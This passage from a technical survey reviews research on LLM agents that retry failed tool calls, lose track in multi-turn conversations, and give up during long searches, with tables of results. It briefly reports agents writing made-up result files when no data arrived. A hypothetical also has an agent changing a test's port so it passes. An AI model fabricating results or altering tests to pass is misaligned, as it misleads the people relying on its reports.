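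One of the paper's theorems, which is meant to give the best number of calls per attempt for a fixed budget of $B$ calls, is wrong. The proof uses $(1-\varepsilon_0)^T(1-\varepsilon_1)^{B/T}$ as the chance that every attempt fails, but $(1-\varepsilon_0)^T$ is the chance that the first attempt *succeeds*. The proof then makes a sign error, so the recommended length is the worst one by its own formula. In the restart model, no intermediate length can be best, because shorter attempts are each more likely to succeed and the budget allows more of them.

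### What a clean retry is worth

The restart model assumes that a clean retry succeeds with probability $p_0$, the success rate over all tasks. To decide whether to restart, a harness instead needs the probability that a fresh attempt succeeds on this task, which has already gone badly once, with the steps that are left. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) shows that this probability can matter more than how well the harness recognises a failing run. A monitor that is right 90% of the time can lower the success rate by 5 points or raise it by 35, depending only on how often the replacement run succeeds.

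A simple example shows this. Suppose half of all runs would succeed if left alone, and the monitor stops 90% of the runs that would fail and, by mistake, 10% of those that would succeed. It then stops half of all runs, made up of 45% that would have failed and 5% that would have succeeded. If a replacement succeeds with probability $R$, the success rate changes by $0.5R - 0.05$, which is a loss of 5 points if $R$ is 0 and a gain of 35 points if $R$ is 0.8.

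Jain and Vedam also ran a small coding agent 194 times on 19 issues from SWE-bench Verified, all from one mathematics library. With one model, restarting appeared to gain 2.29 points, but the whole gain came from a single failed attempt on one task, and later tasks did not reproduce it. With a second model, restarting lost 42.29 points because it often interrupted runs that would have succeeded. None of the 103 comparisons between continuing and restarting met their standard for a statistically supported choice.

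These restarts interrupted unfinished runs, whereas the restart model assumes that an attempt has already failed. They reset the files as well as the context. The results therefore don't refute Yang's claim about contamination, but they show that a fresh attempt can be much less useful than the agent's average success rate suggests.

### Corrective gain

Gumaan asked a narrower question than whether an agent eventually succeeds: does recording a failed call make the model less likely to write that call again? Let $C$ be the context before the call, $a^\times$ the call that fails, and $o^\times$ the error message it returns. The *corrective gain* is

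$$G(a^\times) = \log \pi(a^\times \mid C) - \log \pi\big(a^\times \mid C \oplus (a^\times, o^\times)\big).$$

It is positive if the record has made the failed call less likely, as the harness's designers intend, and negative if the record has made the call more likely.

The record adds two things to the context, the wording of the call and the information that it failed. To separate them, Gumaan also used a neutral observation $o^\varnothing$, which acknowledges the call without saying whether it worked. The *copying term* is the change caused by adding the call with the neutral observation:

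$$\Delta_{\text{copy}} = \log \pi\big(a^\times \mid C \oplus (a^\times, o^\varnothing)\big) - \log \pi(a^\times \mid C).$$

The *meaning term* is the further change when the error message replaces the neutral one:

$$\Delta_{\text{sem}} = \log \pi\big(a^\times \mid C \oplus (a^\times, o^\times)\big) - \log \pi\big(a^\times \mid C \oplus (a^\times, o^\varnothing)\big).$$

The copying term and the meaning term add up to $-G$. Suppose a call has a log-probability of −20 before the attempt, −8 after a neutral record and −6 after an error message. The copying term is then 12, the meaning term is 2, and the corrective gain $G$ is −14. A model that learned from the error would have a strongly negative meaning term.

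The test covered six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Five date from 2024 and one, Qwen3-0.6B, from 2025. The first environment was a simulated office with twelve tools for files, contacts, calendars and messages. In the second, three of the models repaired short Python programs and received the interpreter's real output.

Gumaan used a program to make each failing call by breaking a correct one in a fixed way, such as dropping an argument or misspelling a tool's name. Every model therefore faced the same errors. If Gumaan had collected the models' own mistakes instead, larger models could have faced harder errors because they make fewer easy ones. The program then measured the probability that the model assigned to the broken call in each version of the context, without sampling.

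### Wording outweighs the error message

The corrective gain was negative for all six models. In the simulated office it averaged −17.38 nats (natural-log units), or −1.03 nats per token of the call. The record therefore multiplied the odds of each token by about 2.8. The program-repair test gave nearly the same figure per token, although its actions were much longer and its error messages were real.

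A change of 17 nats makes a call about 35 million times as likely, but the exact string was extremely unlikely to begin with, so this ratio exaggerates the problem. Gumaan therefore also compared four candidate calls, one correct and three wrong, and computed the failed call's share of their total probability. On average, that share rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The last column of the table shows how often *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most likely token, reproduced the failed call exactly.

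| Model | Copying term (nats) | Meaning term (nats) | Share of failed call, before and after | Exact repeat after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 21.7 | 2.2 | 0.14 → 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 16.1 | 2.5 | 0.12 → 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 9.9 | 4.0 | 0.01 → 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 18.3 | 2.8 | 0.01 → 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 3.3 | 0.01 → 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 11.7 | 2.2 | 0.05 → 0.48 | 27% |

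The copying term accounts for 83% of the damage. In the office test, the error message made repeating the failed call slightly more likely, perhaps because an explanation of the error mentions the tool and the argument again. In program repair, the error message helped slightly, but far too little to offset the copying.

The models differed more in what they would actually write. Averaged over the six models, greedy decoding repeated the failed call in 19% of cases, but nearly all of these repeats came from the three SmolLM2 models. Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B never repeated the call exactly. For these two, the record made the call much more likely, but it had been so unlikely before that it still wasn't the first choice.

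Gumaan links the copying to two findings from 2022 about ordinary text generation. Xu and colleagues showed that the more often a sentence has already appeared, the more likely a model is to write it again. Olsson and colleagues described *induction heads*, parts of a network that look for an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came after it.

Further tests on two of the models support the explanation. Shortening the error message to a bare category, or adding the correct argument's name, had no clear effect. Recording the same failure twice made another repeat 3.33 nats more likely than recording it once, and recording it three times added 4.03. The tested call was 13.7 nats less likely when the record held a different wrong call than when it held the tested call itself. The harm thus comes mostly from the particular string in the record rather than from the presence of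 a failure.

Copying raises the probability of everything that resembles the context, including the correct call, which often differs from the failed one by a single word. The correct call's log-probability rose by 4.30 nats on average, but the failed call's rose much more, so the correct call fell further behind.

### Four remedies

If the wording of the failed call does the damage, a remedy should remove it or block it. Gumaan compared four changes to the harness:

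- *A generated description* replaces the failed call and its error with a short line from the runtime, which names the tool and the kind of mistake and adds that the call is not repeatable.
- *A decoder ban* leaves the record alone but prevents the model from writing the failed string again. It blocks only the last token of that string, because a corrected call often starts with the same words.
- *A "do not repeat" instruction* in the system prompt tells the model not to repeat calls that have failed.
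- *Deletion* removes the failed call and its error, so the model sees the context as it was before the call.

In the probability test, the description removed 76% of the harm, though the failed call remained somewhat more likely than before the first attempt. The benefit didn't depend on the description's wording, since a bare note that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well. The instruction raised the log-probability of a repeat by 0.07 nats, which is indistinguishable from zero.

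Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, choose its own actions on 24 office tasks, with at most six steps per task and greedy decoding.

| Harness | Failed calls that exactly repeat an earlier failure | Runs that used every step and repeated an action | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard record | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| "Do not repeat" instruction | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Generated description | 16% | 8% | 33% |
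| Decoder ban | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Description and ban together | 7% | 4% | 33% |
| Failed attempt deleted | 80% | 67% | 33% |

Deletion led to 2.6 times as many exact repeats. The ban clearly reduced them. The description seemed to reduce them too, but with 24 tasks the difference could be chance. The agent solved no more tasks with the ban or the description than with the standard record. With the instruction it solved 14 instead of 10, with no clear change in repetition, and Gumaan does not claim to know why.

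Fewer repeats need not mean more success. In one task, the model had to convert 88 kilometres to miles and save the result to a file. It converted the distance but tried to save the result as `str(54.6806)`, code where the tool expected plain text. With the standard record, it made the same failing call five times. With the ban, it added pieces of the error message to the call as an extra argument, which also failed. The ban stopped the repetition but didn't help the model find out what was wrong. Also, 18% of this model's actions were ordinary sentences where the harness expected a call, and none of the remedies address this problem.

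Like the blocker that Chen and colleagues tried, a ban on repeating calls can do harm when the world has changed and a call should be repeated. Gumaan's tasks did not test this, because their failing calls were themselves wrong.

### Why deletion repeats the mistake

Under greedy decoding, a model given the same context produces the same output. Deleting a failed call restores the context that produced it, so the model makes the same call again. This happened in the kilometre task, where the model made an identical failing call at each of steps 2 to 6, so four of its five failures (80%) were repeats.

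The probability test doesn't contradict this, even though no model wrote the failed call from the clean context. The failed calls in that test were artificial mistakes that the models would hardly ever have made themselves. In a real run, the failed call is the one the model just chose, so under greedy decoding it is by definition the first choice from that context. This is also why Qwen2.5-0.5B repeated artificial mistakes only 3% of the time, but 31% of its failures in free runs were repeats.

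The restart model's formula for clean retries, $1-(1-p_0)^K$, holds only if each attempt is an independent draw. With greedy decoding and an environment that always responds in the same way, every clean attempt is identical, so ten attempts are no more likely to solve a task than one.

Real agents usually sample their output, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the sampling is. At temperature $\tau$, odds of $r$ to 1 between two tokens become $r^{1/\tau}$ to 1, so lowering the temperature increases the likelier token's advantage. Temperature 0 is greedy decoding.

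For example, suppose a wrong and a correct call differ in one token, and at temperature 1 the model picks the wrong one 80% of the time. It makes the wrong call and retries. If the harness deletes each failure, the odds of the wrong call stay at 4 to 1. If it keeps the first failure in the record, and this multiplies the odds by 2.8, Gumaan's average per token, they rise to 11.2 to 1.

| Temperature | Chance of a correct call in four retries, failure deleted | Same, failure kept |
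|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 0.4% | below 0.1% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

In the example at temperature 1, clearing the context before retrying is the better choice, as the restart model implies, because each clean retry can produce a different call, while keeping the record of the failure lowers the chance of a correct one. As the temperature falls, clearing the context still beats keeping the failure, but soon neither gets the agent to the correct call. The example leaves out anything the model learns from the error message. In Gumaan's runs, the agent repeated the failed action far less often with the standard record than when the failure was deleted, so either the message or the mere change in the text often led the model to a different action.

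Sampling doesn't guarantee variety. Qwen3-8B repeated old calls much more often when its context no longer contained a record of them, even though Chen and colleagues sampled its actions. Gumaan argues that a higher temperature would restore the variation that deletion removes, but did not test this. The proposed rule for greedy decoding is that the context after a failure must differ from the context before it by something other than the failed action itself.

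The two studies also retry different amounts of work. Gumaan removes one failed call and keeps the successful steps before it, whereas Yang restarts the whole attempt. A longer retry has more chances to turn out differently. If a sampled agent had a 10% chance of departing from its earlier path at each step, a retry of one step would differ 10% of the time and a retry of 30 steps would differ somewhere 96% of the time, though the new path might still fail.

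A test for a context dead end can go wrong in the same way. Twenty continuations forked from the same files and context at temperature 0 will be identical unless the environment varies. If it doesn't, 0 successes in 20 amounts to a single failure, and a confidence interval that treats the runs as 20 independent trials is meaningless.

### Whether larger models do the same

Gumaan's largest model had 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Within each family, the larger model showed a weaker effect because it copied less, not because it used the error message better. If a straight line is fitted to the six models, the effect would reach zero at 37.6 billion parameters, but that point moves to between 20 and 79 billion depending on which model is left out. Gumaan reports the extrapolation to warn against relying on it.

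*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) comes closest to repeating the test on larger models. It covers 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, all run with greedy decoding. In the first experiment, a call to a simulated tool failed with one of three kinds of error. The model should repeat the call after a temporary error, correct the argument named in the error message after a fixable one, and stop and tell the user after a permanent one. The table shows how often each model responded correctly with the standard record. The Qwen2.5 and Llama models date from 2024, and the rest are newer.

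| Model | Repeats after a temporary error | Corrects after a fixable error | Stops after a permanent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 48% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 2% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 98% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 13% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12% | 80% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42% | 33% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32% | 23% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33% | 38% | 100% |

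Most of these models rarely repeated a failed call even when they should have. Qwen3-8B seems to give up after any error. Llama-3.1-8B keeps calling, but it isn't simply copying, since it changed the argument in 98% of the cases where the message named a fix. If models of these sizes mostly copied their previous call, the first column would be high throughout and the second low.

This doesn't show that the corrective gain has become positive. Greedy decoding shows only the most likely action, and a failed call can gain a lot of probability and still not be the most likely, as happened with Qwen3-0.6B. Each test also included only one failure, while Gumaan found that the pull towards a call grows when it has failed more than once.

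Larger models can still persist with useless calls in a complete harness. Woo and colleagues ran the coding agent Qwen Code on six small tasks in which a data service refused every request because there was no access token. With the standard record, Qwen3-8B averaged 7.7 requests per run and Qwen3-32B averaged 3.8. The models also wrote a result file in 33% and 50% of runs, respectively, and the contents must have been made up because no data had arrived. When the inference engine added a new user message that restated the error and said retrying would not help, both models made one request and reported the problem in every run.

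Their results on removing the failed call are mixed. When the engine replaced the call and its error with a note at the end of the user's original request, Llama-3.3-70B stopped after a permanent error in only 2% of cases, down from 95% with the standard record. It stopped in every case when the engine kept the failed exchange and put the note in a new message after it. Across all models, however, when the note came in a new message, keeping or removing the exchange made less than five points of difference. The note's position seems to have mattered more than the removal. The engine always left a note in these experiments, so they do not test Gumaan's harness that deletes the failure without a trace.

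Woo and colleagues, like Gumaan, found that an instruction can have no effect. When they removed the failed call and attached the note to the user's request, Llama-3.1-8B kept calling the tool in all 60 cases, even when the note told it not to call any tool again. A new user message after the failed exchange made it stop in 59 of 60 cases.

Neither study tested a closed frontier model. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) provides some evidence about commercial models. It counted tasks in which an agent called the same tool with the same arguments more than once. Gemini 3 Flash did this in 30–45% of tasks on two question-answering benchmarks when it planned one step at a time, and in 1.9% and 5.9% when it planned over the full task. With step-by-step planning, the repeated call often came straight after a call had failed or returned nothing. These counts show that a commercial model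 repeats calls, but not whether it copied the failed call from its record or would have chosen it again anyway.

Telling these apart requires the comparison Gumaan made, in which the same model chooses its next action with the failed call in the context, with a description in place of the call, and with neither. Providers of closed models often don't reveal the probability of an arbitrary string, so a test on a frontier model would probably have to sample many next actions and count the repeats. It would also have to do this at several temperatures, because deleting the failure can appear to fix the problem at one temperature and have no effect at another.

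## Experiments that change the context and keep the task: scattered instructions and long searches

Gumaan's test shows how one recorded failure affects the next action, but not whether the context decides the outcome of a whole task. Testing that requires giving the same model the same task in different contexts. Researchers have done this on a large scale with conversations in which a user states a task bit by bit, and with agents that spend a long time searching for an answer.

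### One instruction, whole or in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split instructions from existing benchmarks into short messages called *shards*. One instruction asks how long Jay needs to get 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and finally that 2 melt every 15 minutes. The answer is 5 hours, because 8 snowballs melt each hour and Jay gains only 12. A model that answers just before the last message will probably say 3 hours, and that reply stays in the conversation.

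The main experiment compared three ways of presenting the same task:

- *Full*: the original instruction in one message.
- *Concatenated*: all the shards in one message, as a bullet list.
- *Sharded*: at most one shard per message, with a reply from the model after each.

In the sharded conversations, GPT-4o-mini played the user and chose the shard that best fitted the tested model's last reply. The tested model was not told that more information would follow. The 600 instructions covered Python functions, database queries, API calls, school mathematics, table captions and document summaries. Fifteen models from 2024 and early 2025 attempted every instruction ten times in each form, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

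Every model scored lower on every task in the sharded form than in the full form, by 39% on average. GPT-4.1 dropped from 96.6 to 72.6 on Python functions and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. Scores with the bullet list were 95.1% of those in the full form, so the rewording of the instructions explains little of the drop. Scores fell even though the scoring favoured the sharded form, counting its best answer from any turn while the other two forms allowed only one answer.

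Length can't explain the drop either, because every task needed fewer than 20,000 tokens and most fitted within 8,000. A seventh task, translating a ten-sentence document, showed no loss. GPT-4o scored 35.9 when it received the whole document at once and 40.9 when it received two sentences at a time. The model can translate each pair of sentences without knowing what comes next, so it doesn't have to guess at missing details.

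### Early answers

In the mathematics and Python tasks, conversations in which the model first proposed a complete answer in the first fifth of the turns scored 30.9 on average, and those in which it did so in the last fifth scored 64.4. The later group scored higher for all 15 models. This is a correlation, and some instructions may both invite an early guess and be harder, but the length of the answers supports the idea that models build on their guesses. Successive answers in a conversation grew longer, and the last ones were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the full instruction. Even the correct Python programs were 27% longer. This extra length would be unexpected if the models had started from scratch after the last shard.

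Laban and colleagues also argue that the models lose reliability much more than ability. For each instruction, they defined a model's *aptitude* as its 90th-percentile score over the ten runs, and its *unreliability* as the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. From the full to the sharded form, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. The models could often still solve a sharded task in their better runs, so plain inability can't explain their failures on many of the instructions.

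The spread doesn't show when a conversation went wrong, though. If answers are scored as right or wrong, unreliability takes its maximum value for any instruction that a model solves in two to eight of its ten runs, whether the first reply or the last one settled the outcome. Finding out when it went wrong requires forking the conversation partway through.

### What a fresh conversation restores

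A smaller experiment, on four of the tasks with two models, gives the most useful comparison for context dead ends. In the *recap* condition, the sharded conversation ran to its end, and then the user said the earlier solutions were wrong, restated all the shards as a bullet list, and asked for one more try. In the *snowball* condition, the user repeated all earlier shards with each new one.

| Condition | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
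|---|---|---|
| Full instruction | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| Bullet list in a fresh conversation | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| Sharded | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| Sharded, with a recap at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| Snowball | 65.3 | 61.8 |

GPT-4o scored 14 points lower when it received a list of facts in a recap at the end of a conversation than when it received the same facts in a fresh conversation. GPT-4o-mini scored 18 points lower. The two conditions differed almost only in the old conversation before the list, though the recap also said that the earlier solutions were wrong. If anything, the gap understates the effect of the old conversation, because the recap score includes problems that the model had already solved while receiving the facts in pieces. If each failure had instead been followed by a fresh attempt with the bullet list, GPT-4o would have scored at least 90.9.

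Still, few of these conversations can have been dead ends in the strict sense. The recap recovered 17.5 of the 40.9 points that GPT-4o had lost, or about two fifths of its failures. A context that leaves a 40% chance of success is a handicap, which the model could overcome with a clear restatement. However, an agent working alone has no user to supply one.

Simpler remedies did little. Adding a sentence to the system prompt to warn GPT-4o that the user might not give all the information at once, and that it could ask for clarification, raised its average by about 1 point. Lowering the temperature to 0 for both the model and the simulated user still left an unreliability of about 30 points. Even at temperature 0, commercial models don't always produce identical output, and a single different word early on can change everything after it.

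When a conversation has gone wrong, Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to "consolidate everything I've told you so far" and then start a new conversation. The bullet-list results support starting fresh with complete instructions. But a person had checked those lists, whereas here the model that got lost would write the summary, and it could turn one of its guesses into a requirement. In the snowball case, the summary might say that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 3 hours.

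These experiments study conversations, not agents that use tools. The models wrote database queries and interface calls, but they got no tool results back and had no world state to damage. A user gave them the missing information on a schedule. An agent usually has to find such information itself, and could in principle look for it before committing to an answer.

### Newer models, and edited replies

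The models in the original study are now old, but Laban's team has repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. These figures come from a short news item, so they are weaker evidence than the original study, but they suggest that much of the problem remains in newer models.

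Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the experiment with GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3-14B and the older GPT-4o. In about a third of the 2,989 model-instruction pairs, the model did clearly worse when the instruction came in pieces, meaning that a right answer became wrong or a graded score fell by at least 10 points out of 100.

They then asked how much of the harm came from the model's own earlier replies. They took each finished conversation, kept the user's messages, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the last reply again. Across 2,973 conversations, this raised the score by an average of 2.7 points out of 100. To test whether the shorter context caused the gain, they repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply. On 264 conversations chosen for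 this test, the short version gained 6.9 points and the long version 6.8, so length made no difference.

An average of 2.7 points is far less than the 14 to 18 points that separated a recap from a fresh conversation. Li and colleagues' edit leaves the user's facts scattered over several messages, some of which answer questions that are no longer in the conversation. It also deletes any correct work in the model's earlier replies. The scattering itself may therefore cause much of the harm, while the model's replies add to it in some conversations and help in others.

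Replacing one reply at a time also gives uneven results. Li and colleagues tried this in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than it did with the full instruction, and let the model rewrite everything after the edited reply. At least one edit improved the result in 63.7% of the conversations, but editing most positions made no difference. Among the tasks with right or wrong answers, 48.4% of the failed conversations had a reply whose removal led to success. These percentages overestimate how often one bad reply is to blame, because each conversation got about six attempts and a group chosen for its failures will improve somewhat on any second try. Even so, the edits resemble the repair of one false sentence in the port example, and they show that a single earlier message can matter a great deal.

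Training can remove most of the loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that its training method closed 75% to 100% of the gap between the bullet list and the shards on school mathematics, though the smallest model lost some accuracy on tasks stated in one message.

Evidence from real users is harder to interpret. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses threads of questions from real patients, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third. But each question in a thread is different, so the score may have fallen because the follow-up questions were harder.

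### Searches that end too soon

Laban and colleagues used short conversations, so their experiments did not test context rot. Most research on context rot gives a model one long text and asks questions about it. Chroma, a company that makes databases for AI applications, tested 18 models and concluded that performance becomes less reliable as the input grows (quoted in the notes page *long context*). An agent's context is different because much of it records the agent's own attempts.

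Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied agents that answer hard questions by searching. Search is a good task for studying bad contexts because it changes almost nothing outside the agent. A stuck agent and a fresh one face the same web pages, so environment dead ends are rare. Runs on the same question can differ only in their contexts, sampling and remaining steps.

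The study tested four open models from 2025 and 2026, GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, with context windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. The agents could search, open pages and submit a final answer, within a limit of 100 turns. They worked on 100 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark whose answers are hard to find on the web. They also worked on BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a fixed collection of documents instead of the live web, and xbench-DeepSearch, another set of web questions. In the standard setup, the harness kept the whole record in the context. Each experiment ran five times.

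Xia and colleagues sorted the runs by how they ended:

- *Give up*: the agent states that it can't solve the problem and names no clear answer.
- *Uncertain answer*: the agent names an answer, but its reasoning admits that some requirement is unconfirmed.
- *Confident answer*: the agent names an answer that it takes to meet every requirement.
- *No answer*: the run reaches the limit on turns or context first.

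Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, assigned the labels by majority over five votes, using the final answer and the last piece of reasoning. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 98.7% of 300 runs. Xia and colleagues define an *inconclusive search failure* as a run in which the agent gives up or submits an uncertain answer that is wrong.

In one example, the question asks who governed a state in 2005. The state shares its state bird with another, has the lowest population density in the country, and has a boundary of more than 800 km with a neighbouring state. The agent settled on Alaska, then noted that Alaska borders no other American state. It briefly considered Wyoming and Montana, but submitted the governor of Alaska and suggested that the question might contain errors. The right answer is Shilendra Kumar Singh, who was governor of Arunachal Pradesh in India. The agent noticed the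 contradiction but did not notice that it came from assuming the country was the United States.

On BrowseComp, most failures were of this inconclusive kind:

| Model | Correct | Confident but wrong | Uncertain and wrong | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 35.0% | 11.6% | 33.6% | 19.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 33.8% | 8.0% | 19.6% | 38.6% |
| GLM-5.0 | 44.6% | 10.6% | 26.2% | 18.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 36.0% | 10.6% | 48.2% | 5.2% |

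None of these runs reached the limit on turns or context. Qwen3.5 made about 22 tool calls per question and GLM-4.7 about 28, so the agents stopped with most of their budget unused. This looks like the context anxiety that Anthropic described, but the reason the agents gave was that they couldn't find the answer, not that they were running out of context. Inconclusive failures were less common on the other two benchmarks, at 14% to 27% of runs.

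### Length, difficulty and traces of failure

Accuracy fell sharply as runs grew longer. Short runs that failed tended to end in a confident wrong answer, while long ones tended to end in an uncertain answer or none. These patterns alone don't show that length does harm, because hard questions cause long runs.

Xia and colleagues therefore grouped the questions by how many of a model's five runs succeeded. Even on questions that a model usually solved, a good share of its failed runs were inconclusive, particularly on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus. This nearly meets the better-context condition for a context dead end, since the same model had a high chance of success when it started again from a fresh context. The experiment did not measure the chance of success from the failed run's own context, which requires continuing from that context more than once.

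To examine what the long contexts contained, they had a model label each step as a struggle or not. A struggle meant repeated failed attempts, no progress, or a statement that the agent still couldn't find the answer. Runs with a larger share of struggling steps generally failed inconclusively more often than other runs of similar length, and longer runs did so more often than shorter ones with a similar share. They think traces of failed search make an agent more likely to stop.

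Question difficulty could still explain much of this. An agent will struggle more and give up more often when the answer is hard to find, whatever effect the traces have on it. The two measures also overlap, because an agent about to give up will usually write something that counts as a struggle. A length-matched history of the kind Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe would be a cleaner test.

An experiment on the failed runs is more informative. Whenever an agent gave up or submitted an uncertain wrong answer, the harness told it to continue searching, up to twice per run. For GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp the rate of inconclusive failure went from 58.2% to 57.8%, a net change of two runs in 500. For Qwen3.5 it went from 53.4% to 53.0%, and the changes on the other benchmarks were no larger than 0.2 points. Encouragement with the old context in place was almost useless. (If the questions were simply beyond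 these models, it would have been useless too, so the result needs a comparison with runs in which the context changed.)

### Seven ways to manage the context

Xia and colleagues tried seven methods of keeping the context short. Three summarise the record and differ only in when they do so: at a set length, every 10 turns, or when a high share of the last 10 steps are struggling steps. Three others remove old tool results. One discards all but the latest when the context reaches a set length, another keeps only those from the last three turns, and the third does the same but also summarises when the context grows too long. In the seventh, FoldAgent, the main agent hands parts of the task to sub-agents. Each works in its own context and returns only a summary of its findings, so its failed searches never enter the main record.

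The table shows the results on BrowseComp. All columns but the last are for Qwen3.5.

| Method | Correct | Tool calls | Inconclusive failure | No answer | Correct, GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record kept | 35.0% | 21.7 | 53.4% | 0.0% | 33.8% |
| Summary at 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 57.7 | 2.4% | 38.0% | 49.0% |
| Summary every 10 turns | 46.6% | 53.7 | 1.8% | 38.4% | 44.0% |
| Summary when struggling | 45.8% | 53.4 | 4.6% | 37.0% | 46.8% |
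| Old tool results discarded at 32,000 tokens | 44.6% | 40.8 | 19.4% | 17.0% | 46.0% |
| Results of the last 3 turns kept | 43.8% | 40.5 | 33.8% | 4.2% | 42.0% |
| Last 3 turns kept, plus summaries | 48.2% | 46.8 | 16.2% | 17.6% | 44.6% |
| Sub-agents | 54.0% | 57.4 | 6.4% | 30.4% | 44.0% |

Every method raised accuracy on BrowseComp by at least 8 points for both models, well beyond the variation of 1 to 5 points between repeated runs. Most of the methods scored too close together to rank. The gains were smaller on xbench-DeepSearch, where Qwen3.5 rose from 56.2% to at most 62.0% and one method slightly lowered GLM-4.7's accuracy.

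The methods also changed how the remaining runs failed. When Qwen3.5 summarised at 32,000 tokens, its inconclusive failures fell by 51 points, but correct answers rose by less than 12. Most of the difference was an increase in runs that were still searching when they hit the limit. Discarding old tool results raised the share of confident wrong answers from 11.6% to 19.0%. An agent may be more confident when it no longer sees the evidence against its answer, though the study did not test this explanation.

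Summarising later, at 64,000 tokens instead of 32,000, worked almost as well. Qwen3.5 got 45.0% right instead of 46.6%, a difference within the noise, and used 41.7 tool calls instead of 57.7. Its inconclusive failures rose from 2.4% to 20.2%, while its unfinished runs fell from 38.0% to 16.0%. The lower threshold thus mostly replaced runs where the agent gave up with runs that never finished.

Sub-agents worked best on BrowseComp for Qwen3.5 and for GLM-5.0, whose score rose from 44.6% to 60.0%. For GLM-4.7, they were among the worst of the seven when averaged over the three benchmarks. Xia and colleagues conclude that sub-agents suit models with strong agentic ability, since the main agent has to decide when to delegate and what to ask for. That is plausible, but they tested only three models, and GLM-4.7 had scored only 2.6 points below Qwen3.5 on average when both kept the whole record.

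### Escape from a bad context, or simply more search

Every method in the table at least nearly doubled the number of tool calls, and an agent that searches twice as long should find more answers. Xia and colleagues therefore describe context management as a way of using more computation on a question. To test whether that computation could be better used another way, they ran up to eight fresh attempts at each question, keeping the whole record in each attempt, and combined the answers.

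Combining runs worked better after discarding those in which the agent gave up or expressed doubt about its answer. A majority vote over eight runs of Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp was right 52.7% of the time without this filter and 62.3% with it. For GLM-4.7, the figures were 52.3% and 56.3%. The filter doesn't need the right answer because it relies on the doubt the agent expresses. For Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp, about 78% of confident answers were correct. Simply choosing the run with the fewest turns gave Qwen3.5 54.0%, the same as a single run with sub-agents, but the eight standard runs used about three times as many tool calls as the sub-agent run.

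For a fair comparison, Xia and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of tool calls and gave the context-management methods up to four runs per question with the same filter and vote. On BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus, the best of these methods beat fresh standard runs for the same number of tool calls. On xbench-DeepSearch, where fewer searches ended inconclusively, the fresh runs did as well or better. More search therefore explains the whole gain on xbench-DeepSearch but only part of it on the other two benchmarks.

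The rest isn't necessarily the full value of escaping a bad context, because a fresh run also begins without any traces of failed search. The comparison measures whether keeping a shortened record of earlier findings works better than starting again with nothing, and it did on the benchmarks with many inconclusive failures. The test closest to extra search in the *same* context told agents to continue, and this achieved almost nothing. Taken with the gains from trimming, this is fairly good evidence that the old context was holding some of the agents back, because the models, questions and tools were the same in both cases.

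The study would have given better evidence if it had forked each run when the agent gave up, then continued it from the whole record, a trimmed record, and the question alone, with the same number of further tool calls for each. Instead, it trimmed the record from early in the run, so trimming may have prevented agents from getting stuck without being able to help an agent that was already stuck. The continued runs may also have used few extra searches before the agents gave up again.

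Xia and colleagues left out closed models because their providers usually hide the reasoning that the labels depend on. They also caution that the pattern of failures may differ in other long tasks such as software development, where an agent's earlier mistakes can remain in the files it changed as well as in its context.

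## When the history is cleared but the world still holds the error

Clearing a search agent's context puts it back where it began, but most other agents change the world as they work. Before a reset, a false belief may have led the agent to edit files, send messages or save notes, and the fresh agent has to make sense of what it finds.

In the port example, the project's files were still intact at step 52. Suppose instead that the agent had changed the test to connect to port 9090, where its forwarding program was listening, and had later shut that program down. It had also emailed the administrator to ask for port 8080 to be opened. A fresh agent would correct the spelling and start the service on port 8080, and the test would still fail. The agent wouldn't know from its context that 9090 was a workaround. It might assume the project had chosen that port and move the service there, which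 would make the test pass but break every other program that expects port 8080. It also wouldn't know about the email, so it couldn't withdraw the request.

### Four cases

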